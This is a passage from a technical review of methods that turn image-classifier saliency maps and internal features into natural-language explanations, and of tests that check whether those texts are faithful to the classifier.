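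Next, the program places the region on the Harvard-Oxford cortical atlas, a standard map of named areas of the cortex (the brain's outer layer). It resizes a slice of the atlas to the picture's dimensions and counts the highlighted pixels in each named area. The resizing doesn't adjust the atlas to the shape of the patient's brain, which a tumour may have distorted. The program also excludes pixels outside the named areas when it computes percentages. For example, if 20 of 200 highlighted pixels fall in named areas and 13 of those are in the cingulate gyrus, the record gives that area 65%, although it contains 6.5% of the region. This matters most for pituitary tumours, the largest of the three groups. The pituitary gland hangs below the brain and isn't part of the cortex, so the atlas has no suitable name for it, even if the heatmap highlights the gland perfectly.

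The JSON template holds the network's name, the predicted class, the saliency method and, for each region, the atlas areas with their pixel counts and percentages. It has no field for the class score, the probability, the threshold or the overlap with the true outline. Three language models (Grok3, Mistral and LLaMA) receive this record with a prompt that asks for much more than it contains:

| What the prompt requests | What the record supplies |
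|---|---|
| The network used and the predicted tumour type | both |
| Whether the prediction is plausible given the visual evidence | area names and percentages, but no scan or heatmap |
| The percentage of the tumour in each area | the percentage of the highlighted pixels on named areas |
| What each area does and how the tumour might affect it | nothing |
| Possible treatments and further investigations | nothing |
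| Whether the network needs review or recalibration | no scores or error rates |
| Sources for the report | nothing |

A language model can fill most of these gaps from general medical knowledge, and much of the result may be true, but it isn't evidence about the classifier. In a sample report by Grok3, the tumour "affects" the insular cortex and the anterior cingulate gyrus and might cause altered pain perception or poor decision-making. The record shows only that a thresholded heatmap overlapped those areas after resizing. The report also states that the highlighted regions lie near the brain's surface and its membranes, and cites this as support for the diagnosis of meningioma, which grows from those membranes. The record has no field for either location. Grok3 may have inferred the location from the diagnosis, which would make the reasoning circular.

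None of the scores for the texts would detect this. Nguezet and colleagues measured vocabulary variety, readability and coherence, which they define as the average similarity between neighbouring sentences. Replacing "meningioma" with "glioma" throughout a report would hardly change any of these scores. The best readability score was 18.85, on a scale where 60 to 70 is standard for professional texts, according to the paper. The researchers acknowledge that no radiologist has assessed the reports in practice and that factual inconsistencies may remain.

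### What to say and what to leave out

All of these systems have to leave out most of the map. Feldhus and colleagues studied the choice of what to leave out, using classifiers of film reviews and news articles, where each word has an attribution instead of each pixel. They distinguish the map's faithfulness to the classifier from the text's faithfulness to the map, which they call explainer-faithfulness. A text lacks explainer-faithfulness if it cites a word that is not in the input or reverses the sign of an attribution, however good the map is.

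They also measure how much of the map a text retains. Coverage is the total attribution of the words $v_i$ that the text mentions, divided by the total for the whole input:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i |v_i|}{\lVert S \rVert}$$

The puffin's nine cells add up to 2.9. A text about the head and beak covers $1.6 / 2.9$, or 55%. Adding the back and the rock raises this to 79%. Full coverage would take eight cells and make a tedious sentence, so the aim is to mention only the most influential parts.

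Feldhus and colleagues compared two ways of writing the text. The first uses a program that finds words and phrases with high attributions and inserts them into prepared sentences. The second gives GPT-3.5 the input with a score after every word, such as "movie (0.15)", and asks for a brief explanation. In earlier trials, when the words and scores were in separate lists, GPT-3.5 mismatched them more often. An evidence record for images should probably also keep each region and its score in the same entry.

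Ten people with a background in computational linguistics then tried to guess the classifier's label from the explanations. For film reviews, they were right 94% of the time with GPT-3.5's texts, 91% with heatmaps and 88% with the templates. For news topics, they were right 78% of the time with GPT-3.5's texts and 80% with each of the other two. They still found GPT-3.5's texts the easiest to understand on both tasks.

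A second language model, trained to guess the classifier's label from the text alone, gave a different ranking:

| Text | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 81% |

The texts that people found clearest therefore gave this model less information about the classifier's output. Errors in the texts were part of the reason. GPT-3.5 changed "good premise" to "bad premise" in one review. In more than a quarter of its texts about reviews, it misinterpreted negative scores, apparently because it confused evidence against the label with negative sentiment. For a picture, a field called "evidence against puffin" would be safer than a minus sign alone.

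GPT-3.5 also mentioned the words with the highest attributions less often than the templates did. Those words were sometimes ones that people would not expect to matter, such as "the" or "of". For images, this is probably the most harmful kind of omission. The lettering under the horse would also look irrelevant to a language model that knows what horses look like. It is safer to select regions by the size of their attributions before the language model sees the record, and to state what the selection left out. For the puffin, the record could contain

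```json
{
  "predicted_class": "puffin",
  "map": "Grad-CAM, 3 x 3 cells",
  "threshold": "half the maximum",
  "regions": [
    {"cell": "centre", "content": "head", "attribution": 1.0},
    {"cell": "centre right", "content": "beak", "attribution": 0.6}
  ],
  "content_named_by": "CLIP",
  "coverage": 0.55,
  "largest_omission": {"cell": "bottom centre", "content": "rock", "attribution": 0.4}
}
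```

together with the class score and the effects of hiding each region. A template can turn this into "The head and beak account for 55% of the map's total; the largest part left out is the rock." Feldhus and colleagues concede that template texts are repetitive and won't satisfy lay readers on their own. A language model could rewrite the sentence more smoothly, as long as a program then checks that the regions, signs and numbers are still the same.

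## Describing the classifier's internal features in words

Several systems generate text from the numbers inside the classifier rather than from the highlighted part of the photograph. Some name the classifier's channels one at a time, while others translate its feature vector into words. The feature vector is the list of numbers (2,048 in a ResNet-50) that the last layer uses to compute the class scores.

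### Naming individual channels

The system of Wojciechowski and colleagues, which wrote the "lakeside" explanation, names channels. Relevance propagation picks ten channels of a ResNet-18, and MILAN supplies a phrase for each. Fixed rules shorten the list of positions on the 3 × 3 grid, and GPT-4 receives the JSON record along with one worked example. Part of the record for the lakeside photograph would look roughly like this:

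```json
{
  "predicted_class": "lakeside",
  "neurons": [
    {"description": "water", "positions": ["lower half", "bottom-right corner"]},
    {"description": "volcanoes", "positions": ["upper half"]}
  ]
}
```

The system keeps only the channels with the highest relevance, so it omits those that counted strongly against the label. The positions show where a channel was active, but for an early layer, these may not be the places where its activity raised the class score.

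GPT-4's text for this photograph mentioned volcanoes as well as mountains. A channel labelled "volcanoes" might respond to any steep slope, so when GPT-4 writes that the model "noticed volcanoes", it turns the channel's label into a claim about this photograph.

The last step, from record to text, is fairly reliable. Crowdworkers compared the texts with the records and found unsupported information in 8% of them, omissions in 44% and correct positions in 82%. Omissions are expected because the prompt asks GPT-4 to summarise. But these figures cover only the last step, and a text that summarises its record accurately will still be wrong if the record contains a wrong channel label. Wojciechowski and colleagues test the earlier steps separately by covering parts of the picture and switching off channels.

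### Translating the whole feature vector

A program can compare a classifier's features with any phrase once they are in CLIP's shared space for images and text. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a single linear layer is enough to move them there. They pass ImageNet's training pictures through both networks and look for the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ that minimise the average of

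$$\lVert W f(x) + b - \text{CLIP}(x) \rVert^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's feature vector for picture $x$. This takes no captions or labels. Afterwards, the cosine similarity between the converted features and a phrase's vector measures how well the two match. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

The conversion works surprisingly well. When Moayeri and colleagues sorted ImageNet's classes by their similarity to "red food", American lobsters came out near the top, and the pictures in that class least similar to the phrase showed uncooked lobsters. Vision transformers trained without labels sorted pictures into 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, with 85% accuracy. But most networks barely beat guessing at reading digits. In many pairs of networks the researchers tried, the linear layer captured more than 60% of the variation in the target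 vectors. No phrase can describe a feature that lies in the part the layer misses, even if the classifier's decision depends on that feature.

A larger problem is that the feature vector describes the whole picture. Suppose a classifier represents a photograph by two numbers, 5 for cushions and 2 for whiskers, and its cat score is $0 \times \text{cushions} + 3 \times \text{whiskers} = 6$. The vector $(5, 2)$ has a similarity of $5/\sqrt{29} = 0.93$ with a phrase that means only cushions and $2/\sqrt{29} = 0.37$ with one that means only whiskers, so Text-To-Concept would choose "cushions" even though cushions contribute nothing to the score.

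Text-To-Concept does not use the class score when it compares an image with a list of phrases, so for a given image and list, it returns the same phrases for every class. Yamauchi and colleagues report that it returned "cushions" for a photograph of a cat. For another photograph, which the classifier had labelled "person", it returned "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel".

*Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2025) instead maps phrases into the classifier's own space. Each class has a name and a set of weights in the last layer. According to Yamauchi and colleagues, the method (ZS-NLE) trains a small network to convert the name's text vector into those weights, then puts new phrases through the same network. Sammani and Deligiannis applied it to 38 vision models. An ImageNet classifier supplies only 1,000 pairs of names and weights, nearly all for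 whole objects, so the network has to generalise far beyond its training data to handle a part such as "whisker spots". The method in effect gives "cushions" its own class score, but that score doesn't show whether cushions raised the cat score.

*Learned Visual Features to Textual Explanations*, by Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, introduces TExplain, a method that doesn't need a list of phrases. It trains a translator network on about 14 million captioned pictures to turn a classifier's features into input for a language model. The language model then writes 1,000 sentences about one picture, and TExplain outputs the most frequent words.

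*Unlocking Open-Set Language Accessibility in Vision Models* (2025) criticises similar systems for relying on text from annotators, and TExplain seems to have the same weakness. Captions of cat photos mention beds, so a translator trained on captions may produce "bed" whenever the features suggest a cat.

Taghanaki and colleagues have some evidence that TExplain does more than list what is in the picture. They trained a cat-and-dog classifier on pictures with red apples added to all the cats but not the dogs, then added apples to both in the test pictures. "Apple" was a frequent word in TExplain's text for the cats but not for the dogs.

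However, the result for the dogs is odd. A classifier that has learned to associate apples with cats should treat an apple beside a dog as evidence against "dog". Either this classifier didn't do so, or TExplain failed to detect it. "Bed" was a frequent word for both animals, so the classifier is unlikely to have used beds to distinguish them.

### Weighting each channel by its contribution

In the cushion example, multiplying each number by its weight for "cat" turns $(5, 2)$ into $(0, 6)$, which matches "whiskers" exactly. Zhao and colleagues build TextCAM on this multiplication and take the weights from a class activation map.

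TextCAM first finds a direction in CLIP space for each channel. It collects the training pictures in which the channel is most active and those in which it is least active, and computes CLIP's vector for each. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the direction $p_j$ that best separates the two groups. To explain a prediction, TextCAM adds up the directions:

$$T_c = \sum_j w_j^c \, a_j \, p_j$$

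Here $a_j$ is channel $j$'s average activity in the picture and $w_j^c$ is its weight for class $c$. If the network ends in global average pooling, $w_j^c a_j$ is the channel's exact contribution to the class score, apart from any constant term. $T_c$ is therefore a sum of directions, each weighted by its channel's contribution to the score.

The nearest few phrases to $T_c$ might all mean the same thing, so TextCAM looks for a small and varied set that reproduces it:

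$$\min_{\omega > 0} \ \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert T_c - E\omega \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i \omega_i + \beta \sum_{i \neq j} \omega_i \omega_j \, e_i \cdot e_j$$

Each column $e_i$ of $E$ is the vector for one phrase, and $\omega_i$ is the amount of that phrase. The second term keeps the set small and the third penalises near-synonyms. If "feathered" and "plumed" have a similarity of 0.9, using one unit of each adds an extra $1.8\beta$ to the penalty, so keeping one and adding a different word is usually better. The amounts can't be negative, so TextCAM can't show that a collar counted against "cat".

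TextCAM can also assign every channel to one of the chosen words and draw a separate map for each group. For an American egret, it produced maps for "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" that highlighted different regions. The groups don't overlap, so their maps add up to the original map (before any ReLU). An evidence record could therefore include how much each word contributed, although this depends on assigning each channel to a single word.

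#### The same heatmap with different words

Zhao and colleagues' main test uses CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. They rendered red and blue cubes and balls and trained two classifiers on top of the same fixed network, one to identify the object's shape and the other its colour. For a blue cube, the two Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical, and both highlighted the cube. TextCAM returned "cube" for the shape classifier and "blue" for the colour classifier. For a red ball, it returned "ball" and "red".

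The maps match because the channels that respond to shape and those that respond to colour are active in the same place. The two classifiers weight these channels differently, but a heatmap hides this difference by adding up all the channels' contributions in each cell. TextCAM preserves it because it adds up directions that have meanings.

TextCAM's top word was right for all 100 new pictures per classifier, even with yellow cylinders added as a distraction. But it had only six words to choose from (red, blue, yellow, cube, ball and cylinder), and the "right" word was also the classifier's label. A program that ignored the network and repeated that label would do equally well whenever the classifier was correct. The test shows that TextCAM responds to the classifier's weights and doesn't merely caption the picture, but not whether it would find a reason that differs from the label.

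In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues took a shape classifier trained on pictures in which 90% of cubes were blue, 90% of balls were red and 90% of cylinders were yellow. They trained an extra linear layer to recognise colour, identified the 175 of 2,048 channels it relied on most, and set these to zero. TextCAM's words shifted from colours to shapes, while the heatmaps stayed much the same. On pictures with balanced colours, the classifier's accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.3%.

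This is good evidence that TextCAM can reveal a shortcut that a heatmap doesn't show. The rise in accuracy is harder to interpret. The extra layer, not TextCAM, found the channels, and accuracy also rose from 87.7% to 95.3% on pictures with the original bias, where colour was a helpful clue. Removing a helpful clue shouldn't improve accuracy, so the change probably had another effect too. Setting 175 random channels to zero would be a useful comparison.

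In a third test, the descriptions used mostly shape words for networks trained on sketches and relatively more colour words for those trained on clip art. This difference makes sense, but a program that only described the pictures would have produced it too.

### Drawing the evidence before describing it

Yamauchi and colleagues' system, TEXTER, generates an image of the evidence and then looks for words that fit it. It scores every number in the feature vector by integrated gradients and keeps the six highest-scoring ones. It adjusts an artificial image over 512 steps to activate those six as strongly as possible. The result, called a concept image, usually contains repeating textures and parts of objects.

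TEXTER cuts six patches from the concept image, runs them through the classifier and converts their features with Text-To-Concept's linear layer. It then compares the converted features with 130 short phrases and returns the three closest. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of the phrases from the class name alone, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, writes the other 30 from the photograph and the class name.

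For the cat on the cushions, TEXTER returned "whisker spots". It can also explain different classes in the same picture. When a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, TEXTER gave "slender antennae" and "slender body segments" as evidence for the insect, but "slithering through vegetation" for the snake. Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that the classifier took twigs in the background for legs, though covering the twigs would test this more directly.

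A concept image is useful only if it contains what the classifier responded to. To check this, the researchers ran the concept images back through the classifier and counted how often it gave the original label. They did this with and without a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had eight times as many units as the feature vector has numbers, and 10% of those units were kept active.

| Classifier | Original label, without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
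|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

For the two transformers, the concept images were nearly useless without the autoencoder. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute this to the way transformers mix information across their features, so six of them capture very little of the evidence. Six autoencoder units capture far more. For the convolutional networks, the autoencoder made the results worse. With it, the ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a method that doesn't use labels, gave the original label to fewer than half of its concept images. Words describing an image that doesn't get the original label are poor evidence about the original prediction.

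Even 99% is a fairly weak guarantee. The photograph and the concept image received the same label, but the ViT's scores for all the classes had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 between the two images. The ViT will classify a picture designed to activate strong cat units as a cat, even if the picture lacks some of the evidence in the photograph.

### How faithful the retrieved phrases are

Yamauchi and colleagues first measured how well each method's phrases matched the concept images. TEXTER scored highest on every classifier, but it had chosen its phrases by their similarity to those same images. The researchers then compared the phrases with the original photographs, and Text-To-Concept scored highest, as expected of a method that describes the whole picture. Neither comparison shows what the classifier used to make its predictions.

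A second, more informative test uses CLIPSeg, a segmentation program, to find the region that matches each phrase. The researchers then run the insertion and deletion tests on those regions (higher scores are better for insertion, lower for deletion).

| Classifier | Insertion: random phrases | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | Deletion: random phrases | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
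| ResNet-18 | 0.469 | 0.476 | 0.508 | 0.278 | 0.274 | 0.246 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.280 |
| ViT | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.405 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.270 |

TEXTER came first on these and on both DINO networks, but its lead over random phrases from the same list is small. Text-To-Concept barely beats random choice. The researchers acknowledge that the test can't distinguish "cat body" from "striped pattern", because both cover the same pixels. The test therefore checks where the evidence was, but not whether the phrase describes it correctly, which is the purpose of these systems.

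The same team later criticised its own method. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, argue that similarity in CLIP space is only a correlation and propose measuring a phrase's effect on the class score. Their new method, FaithTrace, finds the small change to the feature vector $z$ that would make it more similar to phrase $t$, and computes how the class score would respond:

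$$D_t = \nabla_z S_c(z) \cdot \frac{v_t}{\lVert v_t \rVert}, \qquad v_t = \nabla_z \cos(Wz + b,\ t)$$

$D_t$ is TCAV's directional derivative with a phrase in place of the example pictures. FaithTrace returns the phrases with the highest $D_t$. The table shows how often each method's top phrase had a negative $D_t$, meaning that moving towards the phrase would lower the class score.

| Classifier | Random phrase | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
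|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.0% | 43.8% | 30.9% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 39.0% | 25.4% | 3.6% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 35.4% | 29.9% | 2.3% |
| ViT | 62.1% | 42.1% | 27.4% | 0.7% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 78.7% | 48.7% | 62.5% | 4.2% |

TEXTER beats Text-To-Concept on four of the five classifiers but does worse on DINO ViT-S/8, where most of its top phrases point the wrong way even though that network's concept images passed the earlier check 89% of the time. FaithTrace's lead is less informative because it picks its phrases by the same quantity that the table measures.

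A phrase can also have a negative value without naming evidence against the class. In the cushion example, the vector $(5, 2)$ can become more similar to "cushions" only by changing direction, mostly by losing whiskers. $D_t$ is therefore about −2.8 for "cushions", although cushions have no effect on the cat score. This may partly explain why random phrases do so badly, even though they come from a list written for the predicted class. Negative values are still a bad sign for an explanation, because an irrelevant phrase is no better a reason than an opposing one.

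### Where the words come from

TEXTER and FaithTrace can return only phrases on their lists, which depend on the predicted class. For the horse photograph with a tag in the corner, GPT-3.5 would list manes and hooves without access to the picture. Qwen2.5-VL would have the picture, including the tag, but its prompt is for features that help to identify a horse. If neither model lists "printed text", no later step can find it, and the output will still be three sensible phrases about horses. Such gaps occurred with FaithTrace on ResNet-18. It always returns the phrase with the highest value, and for 3.7% of the pictures that value was negative, which means that all 130 phrases had negative values.

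TextCAM's default vocabulary doesn't depend on the class, so it is less likely to leave out an unexpected reason. A simple precaution for the class-based lists would be to add the same phrases for suspicious features to every list, such as "printed text", "watermark" and "picture border". Yamauchi and colleagues suggest treating uniformly low similarities as a warning that the right phrase may be missing.

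CLIP can add associations that don't come from the classifier. For a photograph of a bee eater, a colourful bird, Yamauchi and colleagues show that earlier methods returned the phrase "distinctive chirping sound". An image classifier can't have used a sound, so GPT-3.5 or Qwen2.5-VL must have put the phrase on the list of candidates. CLIP presumably rated it highly because it associates the words with birds.

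FaithTrace has this problem in a less obvious form, since it also relies on CLIP to turn a phrase into a direction. When a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat", and most training pictures of that heron show wetlands. The background may well have caused the mistake. But if CLIP places wetlands close to herons, moving the features towards "wetland habitat" also makes them more like a heron's, which would raise the heron score even if the classifier ignored the background. Running the classifier again with a different background would show whether the background caused the mistake.

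*CLIP Free Label Free Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents a method that does not use CLIP. The method matches the classifier's probabilities for its numbered classes with probabilities computed from the text of the class names, and it has worked on more than 40 classifiers. This removes the influence of whatever CLIP learned about images, but the method still needs a text model to represent the words, and that model presumably has associations too.

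As with TCAV's directions, example pictures can lead systems such as TextCAM and MILAN to mislabel a channel before they explain any picture. If the examples show striped fabric, a stripe detector can be labeled a fabric detector, and a text generator then reports fabric in a photograph of a zebra. It is safer to store the phrase as a description of the channel, together with a few of the example pictures, and to write "a channel that responds mostly to striped fabric contributed 2 points to the zebra score". A reader can see from this wording that the label needs checking, whereas "the network detected fabric" sounds like a finding about the photograph.

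## Checking the text against the classifier

Suppose an explanation falsely states that the classifier labeled a picture "puffin" because of the beak. The error could have entered at three points. The map may have highlighted the beak although the classifier relied on the rock below it. The map may have highlighted the right place, but the program that wrote the evidence record gave it the wrong name, as CLIP did when it labeled a bird a "kite". Or the record may have been correct, and the language model added the beak because most descriptions of puffins mention one.

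To see how such errors build up, take some invented figures: the map is right for 90% of pictures, the record for 80% and the wording for 92%. If the errors are independent, all three stages are right for

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.92 \approx 0.66$$

or about two thirds of the pictures. Independence is a convenient assumption and probably a false one, since a cluttered picture could easily cause trouble for both the map and the naming. With the same three figures, the result is 62% if no picture suffers more than one error and 80% if the errors overlap as much as possible. Perfect wording would raise the 66% to only 72%, while raising the record from 80% to 90% would bring it to about 75%. The wording is the easiest stage to check, though, and several recent studies check nothing else.

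### Agreement with the record

In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) measure how closely the text agrees with the attributions it is based on, which Feldhus and colleagues called explainer-faithfulness. They assume that those attributions are faithful to the model, so a text that exactly repeats a wrong map gets a perfect score.

The measurement comes from Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, who work with tables of named features, such as the number of goals a football team scored. One language model writes a text from the SHAP values. Another reads the text and lists every feature it mentions, with the feature's rank, its sign (for or against) and its value. A program compares this list with the original table and computes three accuracies, one each for rank, sign and value:

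$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct statements}}{\text{statements found in the text}}$$

Suppose the record for the puffin gives the head 1.0, the beak 0.6 and the rock −0.4, and the text reads "The beak mattered most, then the head, and the rock also supported the label." The sign accuracy is 2/3, because the rock counted against the label. The rank accuracy is only 1/3, because swapping two regions counts as two errors. Value accuracy can't be computed, because the text states no values. A text that mentioned only the head, and ranked it first, would be 100% accurate on rank and sign, so coverage needs to be measured too.

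The extraction step works well on tables. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues generated 60 texts from scrambled SHAP values, and the program flagged all of them. It wrongly flagged one of 53 correct human-written texts. Pictures would probably be harder, because a text may call the beak a "bill" or "the orange part of the face", and the program has to match each phrase to a region.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used the same approach to compare five language models. The models explained unfavourable decisions, such as a refused loan, for 100 cases from each of four datasets. Sign accuracy ranged from 98.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 71.2% for GPT-4o-mini. In 86% of the sign errors, the text presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible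 falsehoods because they sound reasonable but contradict the attributions. In one dataset, having 1 to 5 years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases.

Some errors occurred when the record contained no reason for the decision. In a third of the student cases, the three most important features all pointed towards passing, but the decision was still unfavourable because the researchers had set the threshold at a 10% predicted chance of failing. In these cases, two models from Mistral described strengths as risks. One text told students who had never failed a class that "you've faced challenges in the past". An image classifier can likewise choose "puffin" when the largest attributions count against it, because every other class scored lower. A language model that has to explain the choice from such a record may well invent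 a reason.

The same check can also be used to repair texts. In the system of He and Martens, a program reports each wrong rank, sign or value to the language model, which then rewrites the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of unfaithful texts fell by 90% after three rounds. The check that guides the rewriting apparently also counts the remaining errors, so a mistake that the extraction step misses would stay in the text and count as fixed. The rewriting also makes the text match the record, whatever the record contains. If CLIP had named the bird a "kite" and the language model had sensibly written "bird", a strict loop would change the word back to "kite".

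For images, the best evidence on this step comes from Wojciechowski and colleagues, who had crowdworkers compare the texts with records. The crowdworkers found unsupported information in 8% of the texts written by GPT-4 and 46% of those written by Llama 3 70B, and omissions in 44% and 64% respectively. However, they judged 58% of each model's texts acceptable overall, so their overall judgments did not reflect the nearly sixfold difference in unsupported information.

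### Testing the text on the classifier

Wojciechowski and colleagues also tested whether their texts identified things the classifier depended on. They compared their system with NLX-GPT and the captioning system Show, Attend and Tell, neither of which has access to the classifier's inner workings.

In one test, annotators read an explanation and covered the parts of the picture it mentioned with white rectangles, up to half of the area. The researchers then ran the classifier again. In the reverse test, the annotators left only the mentioned parts visible. In a third test, the annotators used the text to pick up to five channels from a list with MILAN's description of each, and the researchers switched those channels off. The table shows how often the predicted class changed.

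| Source of the text | Mentioned parts covered (higher is better) | Only mentioned parts visible (lower is better) | Chosen channels switched off (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | 88% | 66% | 66% |
| NLX-GPT | 60% | 84% | 19% |
| Show, Attend and Tell | 50% | 80% | 20% |

The covering test favours longer texts, which makes its result less convincing. The competing systems write much shorter texts, so the annotators presumably covered less of the picture for them. An explanation that mentions water in the lower half and mountains in the upper half gives annotators a reason to cover as much as they are allowed, and hiding half of a picture often changes the label whatever that half contains. The reverse test also favours longer texts, because they leave more of the picture visible. Covering the same total area at random would have shown how much of the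 88% came from the size of the rectangles.

The classifier's label changed in two thirds of cases, even though every part mentioned in the text was visible. Either the texts left out something the classifier needed, or the white surroundings disrupted it.

The channel test is stronger, because a long text gives no obvious advantage when the limit is five channels. Switching off the chosen channels lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.06 and 0.07 for the other systems. The texts reuse MILAN's phrases, so an annotator who reads "water" can look for "water" on the list. But switching off that channel would not change the label unless the channel mattered. The result is good evidence that relevance propagation selected influential channels and that the text kept enough information for annotators to find them.

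A text can pass this test even if the channels have the wrong names. Suppose the channel named "water" actually responds to any smooth blue surface. The annotator would still find it because the text also uses the word "water", and switching it off would still change the classifier's label, so the text would pass despite giving the wrong reason.

The classifier, a ResNet-18, was also unusually weak. It labelled only 41.4% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly, when this design normally reaches about 70%. A weak classifier's top classes may have similar scores, which would make its labels easier to change. The paper doesn't state how many pictures the annotators worked on. A gap of 66% against 20% would be very unlikely to arise by chance even with 50 pictures per system, but nobody has shown that the gap would be as large for a more accurate network.

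The researchers also reran their system on partly covered pictures. On average, 78% of the channels in the new records differed from those in the original records. This shows that the record responds to the picture, although a record of random channels would also have changed.

### Scores that cannot detect a wrong reason

Many evaluations score only the text, without experiments on the classifier. BLEU and BERTScore compare it with a reference text, so their scores are only as reliable as that reference, and a writer who has seen only the photograph doesn't know what the classifier used. The scores also change little when the most important words change. For example, swapping "beak" and "rock" in "The beak supported the label and the rock counted against it" makes a correct explanation false, although the sentence still contains the same words.

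Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measured this weakness with two related scores. They reversed the signs and the importance order of the features before a language model wrote the text, then compared the result with texts that people had written from the true values. The average cosine similarity between the text vectors fell by at most about 0.01, from roughly 0.92. BLEURT, a trained similarity score, fell by at most 0.025, from about 0.5. Both scores fell, as they should, but changes this small would be hard to notice in practice.

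The researchers also tried perplexity, which measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. When they distorted 47 statements themselves, such as explanations of why goals help a team, perplexity rose for 42 of them. But when Llama 3 and Mistral Large wrote texts from reversed values, the perplexity of such statements fell, probably because the models made the false claims sound as natural as possible.

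Readability is even less related to the classifier. Show, Attend and Tell captions pictures without any information from the classifier. In the ratings that Wojciechowski and colleagues collected, its captions scored the same for fluency as the texts from their own system (4.17 out of 5) and higher for ease of understanding (4.32 against 3.71).

A language model can also grade the texts, and its criteria may include accuracy. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 grade 660 explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. Some of the texts came from SHAP or LIME values and some from no attributions at all. The rubric defined accuracy as faithfulness to the attribution values, but the averages out of 5 hardly differed:

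| Attributions given to the language model | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| LIME | 4.57 |
| SHAP | 4.53 |
| None | 4.49 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that language models accurately report whatever information they receive. If so, a high accuracy score doesn't show that a text contains any evidence about how the forecasting model reached its forecast. The choice of language model made a much larger difference, with 4.18 for Llama 3 and 4.73 for GPT-4o.

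For pictures, graders usually compare the text with the photograph. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models classify pictures and explain their answers, then had another model grade the explanations on nine criteria. An explanation counted as free of hallucinations only if someone could verify all its claims in the picture. The grading model's scores correlated reasonably well with those of three researchers (above 0.6 on six of the nine criteria). Because the researchers applied the same rubrics, this agreement shows that the grading model can replace a human grader, but neither the model nor the researchers checked what had produced the label.

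He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, propose two more precise scores. For visual fidelity, a language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there an orange beak?", and a vision-language model answers them from the picture. The score is the share of "yes" answers. Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives. A program removes the answers from the text and estimates how strongly the rest implies each one:

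$$\text{contrastiveness} = \frac{P(\text{text implies the chosen answer})}{\sum_k P(\text{text implies answer } k)}$$

If a text about a black-and-white seabird implies "puffin" with a probability of 0.9 and "razorbill" with 0.6, it scores $0.9/1.5 = 0.6$. Mentioning the puffin's orange beak would raise the score, because razorbills don't have one.

He and colleagues judge a score by how much higher it is for correct answers than for wrong ones. Across three tasks and three models, the average difference was 0.011 for an existing plausibility score and 0.004 for an informativeness score. It was 0.106 for visual fidelity, 0.119 for contrastiveness and 0.161 for their product. An older score, simulatability, reached 0.100, so the improvement over it is clear mainly for the product. The scores may therefore help someone decide whether to believe an answer, but a correct answer can still come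 with a false reason.

For the tagged horse, "because of the mane and the rider" would get full marks for visual fidelity and high marks for contrastiveness. "Because of the lettering in the corner" is closer to the truth about the Fisher vector model. It would also pass on visual fidelity, but it would score poorly on contrastiveness because lettering doesn't imply a horse. Selecting explanations by this score would therefore discard the more accurate one.

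### Swapping the map

A text may also not depend on the map at all. Given the photograph and the label "puffin", a vision-language model could write about the beak whatever the heatmap shows. Replacing the map and checking whether the text changes would reveal this.

The nearest published experiment is the one with reversed SHAP values, which used tables, not images. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found that the texts almost always followed the false order of importance, but 15 to 31% of the signs, depending on the language model, matched the original values instead of the reversed ones the model had received. Ordinary mistakes would explain only about 4%. For one dataset, the researchers checked which signs had changed back, and the most common was the sign for a student's past failures. The reversed values implied that failing classes helped the student to pass, and the language models often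 wrote the opposite.

Those corrections made the texts more accurate only because the original values, which the language models never saw, agreed with common sense. If a classifier does rely on something absurd, such as the lettering under the horse, the same tendency will remove that finding from the text.

No one seems to have published a comparable test for language models that describe saliency maps. The TextCAM experiment with coloured cubes came close, since the picture stayed the same while the classifier changed, but it didn't swap maps. A test for images could keep the photograph, the label and the instructions fixed and change only the map:

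| Map given to the language model | Result if the text follows the map |
|---|---|
| The original map again | the same regions, apart from normal variation between runs |
| A blank map | a statement that no region stands out |
| The map for another class, such as "fire engine" | the regions that are bright on that map |
| A map from the same network with random weights | the regions that are bright on that map, even if they make no sense for a puffin |

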